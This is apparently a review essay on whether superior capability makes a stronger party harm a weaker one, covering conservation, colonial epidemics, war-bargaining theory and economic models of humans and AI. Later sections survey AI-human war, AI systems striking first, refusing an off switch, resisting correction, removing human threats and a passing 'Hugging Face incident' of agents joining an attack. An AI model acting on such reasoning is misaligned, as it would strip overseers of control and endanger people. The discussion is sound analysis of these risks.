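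Goodwill, however, does not guarantee safety. In the 1990s, India's vultures began to die in enormous numbers, and the most common species eventually lost more than 99% of its population. Farmers had been giving sick cattle the anti-inflammatory drug diclofenac, and vultures that ate the carcasses died of kidney failure. Nobody wanted this, least of all the Parsis of Mumbai, who traditionally leave their dead for vultures to eat. After researchers identified the cause, India banned veterinary use of the drug in 2006. Such knowledge is part of capability, and it helped the vultures more than better intentions could have.

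People who come to admire mountain gorillas can also harm them by infecting them with human diseases, which the Ugandan official quoted by Xinhua counts among the biggest threats to the animals. allAfrica's *Gorilla Tourism At Risk As Report Urges Stricter Tracking Rules* describes a survey of 250 people involved in gorilla tourism, which found that guides sometimes herd the gorillas towards convenient viewing places and that parks enforce the visiting rules weakly. On the Australian coast, reports of people unlawfully swimming or interacting with whales rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, according to the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority. For the gorillas, at least, the benefits of tourism have so far outweighed the damage, since the groups that see the most people are the ones that have grown.

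### First contact between human societies

Bengio and colleagues also write that strong imbalances in power between human groups "have generally turned out badly for the underdog". They offer no evidence for this, though many readers will think of the Americas after 1492. The Europeans who arrived had steel, guns, horses and ships that could bring more people every year. Most had also survived smallpox and measles as children, while nobody in the Americas had been exposed to these diseases before. These advantages were not differences in innate ability. The Mexica (Aztec) capital, Tenochtitlan, was larger than most European cities of its time, and Hernán Cortés captured it in 1521 with the help of tens of thousands of Indigenous allies.

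Disease often spread without anyone intending it. Between 1616 and 1619, before the Plymouth colonists arrived, an epidemic killed a large part of the Native population along the New England coast. European traders or fishermen probably brought it. They had come for furs and fish, and they gained nothing from the deaths of their trading partners.

Conquerors usually had aims that conflicted with those of the people they conquered. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, Spanish settlers wanted gold and forced the Taíno to mine it and to grow food. The Taíno population collapsed before the island's first recorded smallpox epidemic began in late 1518. Other diseases may have contributed, but historians put much of the blame on overwork, hunger, violence and the break-up of families and villages.

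The historian Alfred Crosby popularised the term "virgin soil epidemics" in 1976 for outbreaks among people with no previous exposure to a disease. In popular retellings, germs did nearly all the killing and conquest came afterwards. David Jones, a historian and physician, argued in 2003 that such accounts relied too heavily on the idea that people's bodies were defenceless against new diseases. Hungry, displaced and overworked people are more likely to die of an infection, and when a whole village falls ill at once, nobody can fetch water. Paul Kelton argued in 2007 that the English trade in Indigenous slaves helped spread smallpox across what is now the American South, because raiders and captives moved between towns that had previously had little contact.

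Disease also helped conquest. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new ruler, Cuitláhuac, months before the final siege. Many historians now see epidemics and colonial violence as parts of one process, but they disagree about how many people would have died from disease alone. The question is hard to settle because estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 differ several-fold.

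Occasionally someone tried to spread disease. In 1763 British officers at Fort Pitt, in Pennsylvania, gave two Delaware envoys blankets and a handkerchief from the smallpox hospital. Smallpox was already circulating in the area, so it's unclear whether these items infected anybody. The officers' intention was hostile, but no such attempt explains the New England epidemic.

In West Africa, immunity favoured Africans instead. Europeans had guns and ocean-going ships there too, but malaria and yellow fever killed newcomers so quickly that for centuries most of them stayed in forts and trading posts on the coast. They still did terrible harm by buying enslaved people, often from African rulers and merchants. But despite their advantage in weapons, they did not conquer most of the interior until the late nineteenth century, when quinine protected them from malaria and European governments were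 competing for territory.

Brazil's treatment of isolated peoples reversed, as the treatment of gorillas did. For much of the twentieth century, government agents sought out isolated groups in the Amazon, some sincerely hoping to protect them from ranchers and settlers. Many of the people they contacted died of influenza and measles. In 1987 the government's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, adopted a policy of leaving isolated groups alone unless they were in serious danger. The gap in technology had not narrowed. The policy changed because officials had learned that their visits spread deadly diseases. It protects people only where the state keeps loggers and miners out.

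### How much the record can prove

People are the stronger party in all these cases, and whales and gorillas both recovered during the same few decades of conservation, so the cases are closer to one observation than to several. People's aims also weren't assigned at random. For example, demand for whale oil fell as concern for whales grew, and it's hard to say how much each contributed to the whales' recovery.

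A recovery shows that harm can shrink while the capability gap stays wide, which counts against the idea that capability alone sets the outcome, but it doesn't show that the weaker party escaped harm. Mountain gorillas have a recovery score of only 25%, where 100% would mean a viable population throughout the natural range, playing its normal part in the forest. Only the rats have clearly ended up above their baseline. The eastern Australian humpbacks may have too, but whalers had first killed nearly all of them.

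Survivorship bias also distorts the record. A species can recover only if it lasts until people change their minds, so the 680 extinct vertebrates could never appear in a list of reversals. The examples here are nearly useless for estimating the odds of recovery, because they include some of conservation's best-known successes.

The analogy may be too gloomy, because people design AI systems. But human aims changed partly through feelings an AI system might lack, such as pity for animals or embarrassment at what one's grandparents did.

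### Why a pessimist can accept all of this

Someone who worries about superior capability could accept that aims decide the outcome and still find the record alarming, because people have sometimes done most of the damage to a species before trying to protect it. Southern right whales in the southwest Atlantic were down to about 3% of their original number by the 1830s, and legal protection came a century later. Gorillas got intensive care only when a few hundred remained.

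The gorillas also had no say in the change. Their recovery depends on budgets, tourists and peace in three countries, none of which they can influence. They live entirely inside protected areas, and dense human settlement leaves them almost no room to spread, according to *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas*. Senckenberg warns that their recent gains could quickly disappear without continued protection.

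Some species died out before people had time to start caring about them. In 1741 a shipwrecked expedition in the North Pacific came across Steller's sea cow, a huge, slow relative of the manatee. Hunters who came for sea otter furs killed the sea cows for food, and by about 1768 the species was extinct. The hunters had only small wooden boats and no hostility toward the animals. People might well have come to care about sea cows, as they later did about whales, but 27 years was not long enough. A stronger party that acts much faster than eighteenth-century hunters would leave even less time for its attitude to change.

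## Unequal power and the likelihood of war

A weak state facing a strong one can usually fight and negotiate, unlike Steller's sea cows when people hunted them, and it may be able to make force not worth using. Political scientists have long argued about whether a strong state's power is in itself a reason to fear it, and they have counted how often wars break out between equal and unequal states.

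### Capability and intent

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer proposed a formula for how threatening one state looks to another:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer multiplies capability by intent, so the threat is zero if either is zero. Under this formula, a huge army poses no threat without hostile intent, and nor does a hostile government without an army. The formula describes the threat that leaders perceive, which may differ from the actual danger. It also leaves out harm caused by indifference. The builder has no hostile intent towards the ants, so the formula gives a threat of zero even though her excavator destroys their nest.

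Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that weaker states tend to join the weaker of two coalitions, because "it is the stronger side that threatens them". Stephen Walt replied in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states ally against threats, and that how threatening a state is depends on its total power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States during the Cold War, even though the United States and its allies were much richer than the Soviet bloc. Waltz's argument implies that they should have sided with the Soviet Union.

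John Mearsheimer defends the focus on capability in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that leaders can count another state's tanks but can never be certain of its intentions, least of all its future ones, so they must treat its power as dangerous. In Singer's terms, the estimate of intent never falls to zero, so perceived threat grows with capability.

But leaders can be much less sure of one state than of another. Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons are less threatening to the United States than 5 North Korean ones. By Singer's formula, Americans therefore rate North Korea's hostile intent more than a hundred times as high as Britain's.

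The United States is far stronger than either country, so Wendt's example doesn't tell us how the weak see the strong. Canada is a better test. For decades few Canadians saw their neighbour as a military threat, although it could have overrun them. After Donald Trump began saying that Canada should become the 51st state, many more Canadians told pollsters that they saw it as one. American forces were about as strong as before, so the new fear came from a change in apparent intent, as Walt and Wendt would expect. Mearsheimer could reply that intentions which had seemed friendly for generations came into doubt within months.

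### The bargaining model

Two states that want the same land still have a reason not to fight over it, since war destroys things that both would rather keep. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders go to war despite these losses.

Suppose states A and B are dividing a territory of size 1, and each wants as much of it as possible. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs them *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ. On average, A gets *p* − *c*ᴀ from fighting and B gets 1 − *p* − *c*ʙ. These two values are the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining between them fails. If *x* is A's share in a peaceful deal, both sides prefer the deal to war when

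*p* − *c*ᴀ < *x* < *p* + *c*ʙ

Since war is costly, a range of such deals always exists if the sides can divide the territory finely enough and don't enjoy gambling. The table shows three cases in which A is stronger and war would cost the weaker side 0.1.

| A's chance of winning | A's cost of war | A's share in a deal | What B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.1–0.3 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.98–1 | 0–0.02 |
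| 99% | 1.2 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

In the first case, A expects 0.7 from a war and B expects 0.1, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 to war. In the second case, peace is still possible, but B keeps at most 0.02. If B would have had half the territory in a world without A, such a deal leaves it at least 0.48 worse off, so a weak state can be unsafe even when it is at peace with a strong one.

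In the third case the odds of victory are the same, but A has no credible threat, because an invasion would cost it more than the land is worth to it. Fearon measures the cost of war relative to what a state stands to gain, so a state that sees little to gain has a high cost even if it would lose few soldiers. The stronger side's aims therefore matter as much as its army, and even a huge military advantage is of little use to it against a neighbour that has nothing it wants.

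The model also assumes that the two sides already have conflicting aims. It is about when such a conflict turns violent, and its first result is that even very unequal parties need not fight. Leaving aside what each side already holds, the balance of power affects how they would divide the territory more than whether they would fight over it.

How much each state already holds also matters. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from a war than it has now. In the first case, A would be content if it already held 0.75 of the territory, because it would expect only 0.7 from a war. If it held half, it could credibly threaten to fight for more. A state may therefore be more dangerous when it has much less than it could take by force, whether or not it is the most powerful state.

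### Why bargaining fails

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to reach a deal. One is that they may disagree about who would win and have reasons to bluff. Suppose two people can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If both know the odds are even, each expects $30 from a fight, and many splits are better for both. But if each is certain of winning, each will demand at least $80, and no split can satisfy both.

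Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, which Japan started and won, Russia's leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack. Japanese leaders had better intelligence about both armies, but they couldn't tell the Russians how strong Japan was. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and revealing Japan's plans would have made those plans less likely to work.

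Fearon's other reason, which he calls a commitment problem, is that the sides may agree on the odds but be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. This can happen because attacking first brings an advantage, because one side is growing stronger, or because the thing they are bargaining over is itself a source of power. He also considers things the sides can't divide, such as a throne, but thinks one side could usually compensate the other with money or concessions on other issues.

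### Are equal or unequal states more likely to fight?

One old view is that a balance of power keeps the peace because neither side can count on winning. A rival view is that preponderance, a large advantage for one side, keeps the peace because the weaker side gives in. Fearon's model by itself supports neither view. The range of acceptable deals is *c*ᴀ + *c*ʙ wide for most odds of victory, and it shrinks but does not disappear when one side is almost sure to win.

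In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler studied pairs of leading powers from 1860 to 1975. They counted no wars in the four periods when the powers in a pair were unequal, none in the six when they were roughly equal and neither was overtaking the other, and five in the ten when they were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other. The sample is small, and the wars were not independent, since each world war involved several pairs at once.

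Stuart Bremer used a much larger sample in *Dangerous Dyads* (1992). He took nearly every pair of states from 1816 to 1965 and checked each year whether a war had begun between them, which gave him about 200,000 observations. War was less likely where one state had an overwhelming advantage, but four other conditions mattered more. States were more likely to fight if they were neighbours, and less likely if they were allies, had advanced economies or were democracies.

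*Parity and War* (1996), edited by Kugler and Douglas Lemke, extends the theory from great powers to smaller states, such as local rivals in South America. In this theory, parity is dangerous mainly when the challenger is also unhappy with the existing order. So even those who think parity leads to war usually add a condition about what the states want.

William Reed pointed out in 2000 that states which get into disputes are not a random sample, so he analysed the start and escalation of disputes together. He found that disputes were more likely to begin between states of similar power. Once he allowed for this, similar power did little to predict which disputes would become wars.

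All these studies also depend on how they measure power. The usual measure combines military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, urban population and total population. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel showed that a state's share of these capabilities predicts who will win a dispute barely better than random guessing. They used machine learning on the same data to build a measure that was about ten times better. They repeated a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues with the new measure and found that conflict was always most likely when the state with fewer benefits had the advantage in power. This fits Powell's idea of a dissatisfied state and counts against the simple view that preponderance keeps the peace.

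Perhaps no measure will ever predict individual wars well. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war depends partly on chance.

A more serious problem is that these studies count wars, which leaves out harm done without one. In June 1940, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave in to Soviet ultimatums without a war, and by August they had lost their independence. A count of wars would miss these cases and make small states look safe beside a large one. If weak states often give in, the finding that very unequal pairs of states seldom fight may show only that the strong can get what they want without fighting.

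### Hobbes and animal contests

Thomas Hobbes thought equality led to war. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people are roughly equal by nature, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so when two people want something only one can have, "they become enemies". He thought fear and the desire for glory also led people to fight. As a remedy, he proposed a ruler far more powerful than any subject.

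Hobbes's argument therefore suggests that a wide capability gap would reduce fighting, since the weaker party would have little hope of winning. The weaker party might still fare badly. Hume later asked what justice would require towards creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker reached a similar conclusion about animals in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). Suppose two animals want food worth 10 points, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that subtracts 5 points. At even odds, each gains 2.5 points on average by fighting, which is better than leaving with nothing. An animal with a 10% chance of winning loses 3.5 points on average, so it does better to leave. If both can tell which is stronger, the weaker one should retreat and neither should get hurt. Fights become more likely when the animals are closely matched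 or can't judge each other accurately.

Rival red deer stags often roar at each other and may then walk side by side before either attacks, which gives each a chance to judge the other. Many contests end at one of these stages. But a weaker animal may also give up because it has reached its own limit, without having judged its opponent. Biologists have found that both processes can produce much the same pattern, in which closely matched animals fight longest.

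The weaker animal must also have something to gain by leaving. In 1987 Alan Grafen described what he called the desperado effect, in which an animal with no other chance to breed may fight a stronger rival because it has nothing to lose. And retreat settles the conflict only if the stronger animal wants the food or the territory, not the weaker animal itself. A fox hunting a rabbit, for example, won't stop because the rabbit gives up its place in the field.

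### Fear between parties that want peace

Fights can also start between parties whose aims don't conflict. The best-known treatment is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to make itself safer leave another less safe, even if the first state doesn't intend this. A country might buy missiles for its own defence, but its neighbour can't be sure what they are for and buys more of its own. Fearon objects that the security dilemma explains an arms race better than a war, because it doesn't explain why the two countries can't reach a deal that both prefer to fighting.

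A first-strike advantage could explain a war between evenly matched sides. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning an ordinary war but a 70% chance if it attacks first, and each loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed territory by fighting. Each side then expects 0.6 from attacking first, so it will keep the peace only if it has at least 0.6 of the territory. No division can satisfy both sides, because their shares would have to add up to at least 1.2.

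Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, describe a "Hobbesian trap", in which a small chance of meeting a real aggressor can make peaceful states attack. For example, suppose attacking lowers each of two countries' payoffs by an amount that the other can't observe and that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Attacking a country that waits also adds 0.05 to the attacker's payoff, and a country that waits while the other attacks loses 1.

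One country in twenty has a cost below 0.05 and will attack whatever it expects the other to do. Given this 5% chance of being attacked, a country with a cost of 0.09 would lose 0.05 on average by waiting but only 0.0425 by attacking, after subtracting the likely gain, so it attacks. The chance of an attack is now almost 10%, which gives countries with slightly higher costs a reason to attack too. This continues until nearly every country attacks, although 95% of them would have preferred that neither side attack.

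Those 95% have no conflict of objectives in the middle sense, because each could get the outcome it ranks highest without harming the other. They fight because each is vulnerable and can't tell whether the other is an aggressor. If a country attacked while waiting lost only 0.5, the cascade would stop after about 9% of countries had a reason to attack.

A wide gap in power can also stop it. Suppose the stronger country loses only 0.05 if it is attacked by surprise, with all else unchanged. Fear then gives it no extra reason to attack, so only one strong country in twenty attacks, as does about one weak country in ten. Mutual fear is more dangerous between countries that can badly hurt each other than between a strong country and a much weaker one, though the weaker one still has plenty to fear.

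Scholars dispute how often the trap causes real wars. Baliga and Sjöström note that people often cite the First World War as an example, but that the historian Fritz Fischer thought Germany wanted to expand. Fearon points out that Europe's leaders had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914, so a first-strike advantage can't have made war unavoidable. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. He also doubts that a few states would fail to coordinate if they all preferred peace and could talk. Baliga and Sjöström agree that talking can help, but in their model only a binding treaty can generally prevent the trap.

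### When power is shifting

A state may also attack because it expects to become weaker. Its rival could try to prevent the attack by promising generous terms for years to come, but the rival will have reason to break that promise once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining state may fear the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack.

Powell shows that the danger depends on how large and sudden the shift is. Suppose war permanently destroys a share *d* of whatever the two sides are dividing, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If the declining side cares enough about the future, it will attack now when

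Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a fifth of the total, an expected jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause a war. If war would destroy half, the jump would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. This may understate the danger of very destructive wars, because people can sometimes rebuild what a war destroys, and a patient state might accept a temporary loss for a permanent gain.

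A small gap in capability that is about to become large may give a side this reason to attack, even though a large gap that stays the same does not. The attacker can be the side that is still ahead, if it fears that the other side will become more capable. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives the example of Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

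Powell finds that the same mechanism explains first strikes and wars over places that make their owner stronger. A side that waits gives its rival the chance to attack first, and a side that gives up a mountain pass, for example, may face further demands that are harder to refuse. If each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the sides may never fight, but the weaker one may lose its territory piece by piece.

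In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, among other territory. Fearon reports that the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use these gains to press for more. The Soviet Union invaded, and Finland eventually lost about a tenth of its land, more than Stalin had demanded, but remained independent. The three Baltic states had let in Soviet garrisons that autumn, which made resistance much harder when the ultimatums came in 1940. These cases show why a weak state may reject a small demand even when it could easily bear the loss. They don't prove that a weak state should fight, because Finland differed from the Baltic states in other ways and some 25,000 Finns died.

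### War between people and AI systems

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a possible war between AI systems and humanity. He assumes that the systems have goals that conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. He bases the first assumption on the difficulty of alignment and on instrumental convergence, so he doesn't infer the danger from capability alone. He also accepts that most conflicts, even serious ones, never lead to war.

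Human-level power matters because much weaker systems would pose little risk, and bargaining models don't apply to much stronger ones, since they have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills". In Fearon's model, as one side's advantage grows, its chance of winning approaches 1 and its losses from fighting approach 0, so it will accept a deal only if it gets almost everything. Nothing in the model then protects the weaker side, which has to hope that the stronger side cares about it, still needs something from it, or doesn't want what it has.

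Goldstein expects both of Fearon's problems to be unusually severe within the range he considers. People and AI systems could easily disagree about who would win, because a score on a test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of military victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and people don't understand well how these systems reach their decisions. Some leaders might not believe that an AI system could fight, so they would see no reason to bargain with it.

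Goldstein also expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, especially if AI systems help to improve their successors. People might then attack AI systems while they still could, and systems that expected this might attack first. Compromise would be difficult because some of the main disputes would be about power itself. An AI system that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would people who let the system improve itself.

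Goldstein's third concern is that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or avoid certain weapons because each has something similar to lose. In his example, both sides get a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and only 0.1 from a total one. But a side that holds back while the other doesn't gets nothing, so each needs a reason to expect the other to hold back. AI systems may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

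His remedies mostly leave the AI systems' goals unchanged. He suggests measuring AI capabilities better, slowing their growth, trading with AI systems, and giving them a place in democratic institutions or even their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Slowing the growth of capabilities would reduce the risk of a sudden shift in power and prolong the period in which people can bargain with AI systems. If the systems became too capable for bargaining to work, the other measures might do little, because the systems would no longer need to respect the agreements.

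The argument is simplest if people and AI systems form two opposing sides, and they may not. Goldstein says his analysis also covers a single system or a swarm of systems, as long as they can fight together. But many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident didn't join the attack, so even agents in the same test may not act together. In a real conflict, each side might include both people and AI systems. Goldstein proposes building AI systems that think in very different ways, to make it harder for them to unite against us.

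A sudden gain in AI capability could also lead to war between states, even if the systems had no goals of their own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider whether the United States or China might attack to stop the other from gaining a decisive lead. They give several reasons to doubt it: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues think either might still risk nuclear war to prevent such a lead, especially if it were clear that the other's best systems were already improving themselves very quickly.

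## Dependence, exchange and care as protection for the weaker party

A party too weak to do much damage in a war has to rely on the stronger party needing it or caring about it. A farmer could easily kill his sheepdog, but then he would have to round up the sheep himself, and he may also be fond of the dog.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a well-known reason to expect a far more capable party to trade with a less capable one. Suppose an AI system can make 100 parts or 50 meals in an hour, a person can make 1 part or 2 meals, and both have a use for parts and meals. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 2 parts for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a part. If they trade at one part per meal, she can spend an hour making 2 meals and swap them for 2 parts, which is twice what she could have made herself. The AI gets 2 meals for 2 parts, instead of giving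 up 4 parts to make them itself.

The person has a comparative advantage in meals, which means she gives up less of other things to make them. She would keep this advantage even if the AI were a million times faster at both jobs, because it would still give up 2 parts for each meal it made.

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. Smith's 2026 repost of the essay gives the example of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 an hour, but using the AI as a doctor would mean losing $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to let the human see the patient. The argument requires something that limits the amount of AI without also limiting people.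 Smith thinks computing power does this, because AI needs it and human brains don't.

All this assumes that the person keeps the land and energy she lives on. Suppose the AI could take them and use them to make meals itself. At one part per meal, it gains the equivalent of only one meal from each hour she works, because it gets two meals for two parts, which take it as long to make as one meal. If the land and energy that sustain her for that hour would yield it more than two meals, it would gain more by taking them than by trading, even if she gave it everything she made. She would still have a comparative advantage, but this guarantees only that both can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, not that the AI can do better by trading than by taking what she lives on.

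Smith himself makes an exception of this kind. If AI's owners could turn energy directly into more computing power, they might, without stealing anything, bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. He points out that farms use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. He doubts AI would have so severe an effect, because chip factories are expensive for reasons that have little to do with energy and because most governments would step in. But in the repost he says the real economic danger is AI using up land and energy, and he favours some limit on data centres.

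### Wages when AI can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He calls a kind of work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, which is probably true of producing energy. Comparative advantage wouldn't keep any of this work exclusively human in the long run. Human labour is limited, so a bottleneck left entirely to people would hold back the rest of the economy, and automating it would eventually be worthwhile. People could still work alongside the machines, or do work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts and hospitality.

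Their wages would then depend on how much computing power it takes to replace them. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 3 units of computing power, and each unit could otherwise produce $40 of output, she can earn up to $120 an hour. Doubling the economy's computing power makes the economy much larger but leaves her wage unchanged.

Workers' share of total income therefore shrinks. If it would take 1,000 units of computing power to replace all human work, workers get at most half of all income when the economy has 1,000 units, a tenth when it has 9,000, and a hundredth when it has 99,000.

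Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before such AI existed, so people need not become poorer. But he assumes that everyone receives the market value of what they contribute, which rules out theft. He also measures output as a single quantity, so the model doesn't show what happens if land and energy prices rise faster than wages. When workers receive 1% of all income in this model, a strike by all of them would cut output by only about 1%.

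### How much dependence is enough

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks when people would be better off with a far more capable AI than they were before it. In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources. People's welfare from a share *x* is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive the resources are when people use them. Before AI, people have the whole unit and *s* is 1, so their baseline welfare is 0.632.

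Let *x*ₕ be the share they need to match that baseline once AI exists. This share can be small because AI makes resources more productive. If *s* rises to 10, people need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before.

Independence, θ, is the share of its output that the AI could still produce without people. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people and they can't hurt it. If it cooperates with them and leaves them a share *x*, it produces 1 − *x* of what it could produce with all the resources and their help. Without them it produces θ. It will therefore cooperate only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, and exchange can keep people above their baseline only while

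θ < 1 − *x*ₕ

If people need a tenth of the resources, independence has to stay below 0.9. At 0.8, the AI would give up as much as a fifth of the resources to keep their help, which is more than they need. At 0.95 it would give up at most a twentieth, which is too little. (If keeping human labour and infrastructure going takes more than *x*ₕ, that larger share sets the limit instead.)

The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition. An AI that becomes a thousand times as productive with people's help also becomes a thousand times as productive without it, so their help is worth the same fraction of its output. People and the AI can therefore both benefit, however large the capability gap, as long as the AI still needs people. Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, because it may learn to do all human work and robots may take over the supply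 chain for computers. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the model, and new kinds of work for people might keep appearing.

Being needed also does not guarantee good terms. An AI with all the bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working, unless they could do better by refusing. If that took a twentieth of the resources in this example, their welfare would be 0.39, well below the 0.632 they had before, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions. In 62% of them, some division would have left both sides better off, but an AI that did not care about people left them better off in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose to test, so they are not probabilities.

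Which people the AI needs also matters. If several groups can supply the same thing, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. In one calculation, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, and this group stays above its baseline until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about it at all. Everyone else needs a lot of care from the AI to stay above theirs when independence is only 0.5, because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose.

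People might also protect themselves by threatening to do damage. If they could destroy a share γ of the AI's full output, the limit on independence would rise to 1 − *x*ₕ + γ. Against a fully independent AI, people who need a tenth of the resources would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output. Suppose they can destroy at most 5 units. That is half the output of an AI that produces 10 units, but only 0.5% of the output of one that produces 1,000. Capability therefore matters directly here, because the same threat deters the AI less as its output grows. An AI restrained only by this threat would be better off without people, which gives it a reason to look for ways to remove the threat.

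### How much an independent AI would have to care

If the AI needs nothing from people and they can't hurt it, they can stay above their baseline only if it cares about them. Mohseni gives human welfare a weight of α in the AI's objective and its own output a weight of 1 − α. Leaving people the share they need costs the AI κ*x*ₕ of its own output, where κ is its capability, and gives people their baseline welfare, *b*. For this to be worthwhile by the AI's own objective, α has to be at least

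κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + *b*)

With a needed share of 0.1 and a baseline of 0.632, the minimum rises with capability.

| Capability | Minimum weight on human welfare |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

These numbers depend on the units used to measure the AI's output, so they don't mean that an AI has to be 94% or 99% "aligned" in any everyday sense. If the units were ten times as large, a capability of 1,000 would become 100 and the minimum would fall from 0.99 to 0.94, although the AI would be the same.

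The required weight's rise towards 1 doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on the AI's goal. Mohseni assumes an open-ended goal, so extra resources become increasingly valuable to the AI relative to their value to people. If the goal is bounded, the required weight stops rising. It also stays constant if AI makes resources more useful to people as fast as it becomes more capable. For example, if capability rises from 10 to 1,000 while the share people need falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the minimum weight remains 0.61. This could continue only up to a point, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

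Developers also have to get the AI to care about people's real welfare. If it cares instead about a measure that only half reflects that welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are, a weight of 0.9 on that measure protects them no better than a weight of 0.82 on their real welfare would. Mohseni also argues that competition between variants of an AI tends to erode this care.

### If the AI wants nothing that people have

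Losing the benefits of exchange is not the same as being harmed. Mohseni credits the writer Matthew Barnett with the objection that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything from people will leave them at their baseline. They simply go back to living without it. (If they have forgotten how to, as the farmer did who sold her tools, they may end up lower, but the model doesn't cover that.)

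So even in this pessimistic model, superior capability and complete independence don't lead to harm unless the AI wants something that people have. Outbidding them for land and energy, as in Smith's exception, would then be enough to harm them without any fighting.

People might still lose something they value even if the AI left their resources alone. They may want to be able to correct it, and an AI that is pursuing a goal has a reason not to let them. Mohseni gives this control a weight *c* in human welfare. Let ρ be the probability that people with full control would use it to correct the AI, and let *g*, which can't be greater than 1, be the value the AI gets from its goal if nobody corrects it. If the AI has all the bargaining power, and no amount of extra consumption could make up for losing all control, people can stay above their baseline only if the AI's weight on their welfare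 is at least

ρ*g* / (ρ*g* + *c*)

Suppose *c* is 0.3 and *g* is 1. If people would correct the AI with a probability of 0.9, it has to give their welfare a weight of at least 0.75 to accept oversight. If the probability is only 0.1, a weight of 0.25 is enough. Better oversight requires a more caring AI because the AI loses more by accepting it.

This requirement applies even to an AI with a bounded goal, and it doesn't grow with capability. But the harm still involves a conflict, because people want to be able to correct the AI, and it would achieve its objective better if nobody did.

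### Why a misaligned AI might tax people instead of ruining them

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful, although the AI in his model gives human welfare no weight. It wants zinc, which people produce. He starts with an AI that people can still punish, for example by limiting its electricity. If people lose less by punishing a theft than by letting it go, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc instead.

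He then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people will move to a rival's territory, leaving the AI with less to take in the future. It may therefore take only as much as it can without driving them away.

If people have nowhere to go, the AI still has an interest in what they will produce next year. Suppose it can take everything now and get 10, after which people produce so little that it gets only 1 a year. Or it can take 4 every year and leave people enough to keep working. If δ is what it would give up now for one unit next year, it will choose the second option when

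δ × (10 − 1) ≥ 10 − 4

So it will tax people if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. The economist Mancur Olson made a similar argument about dictators. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. He warns that researchers who try to make AI safer by having it care only about the near future might make a powerful system more destructive.

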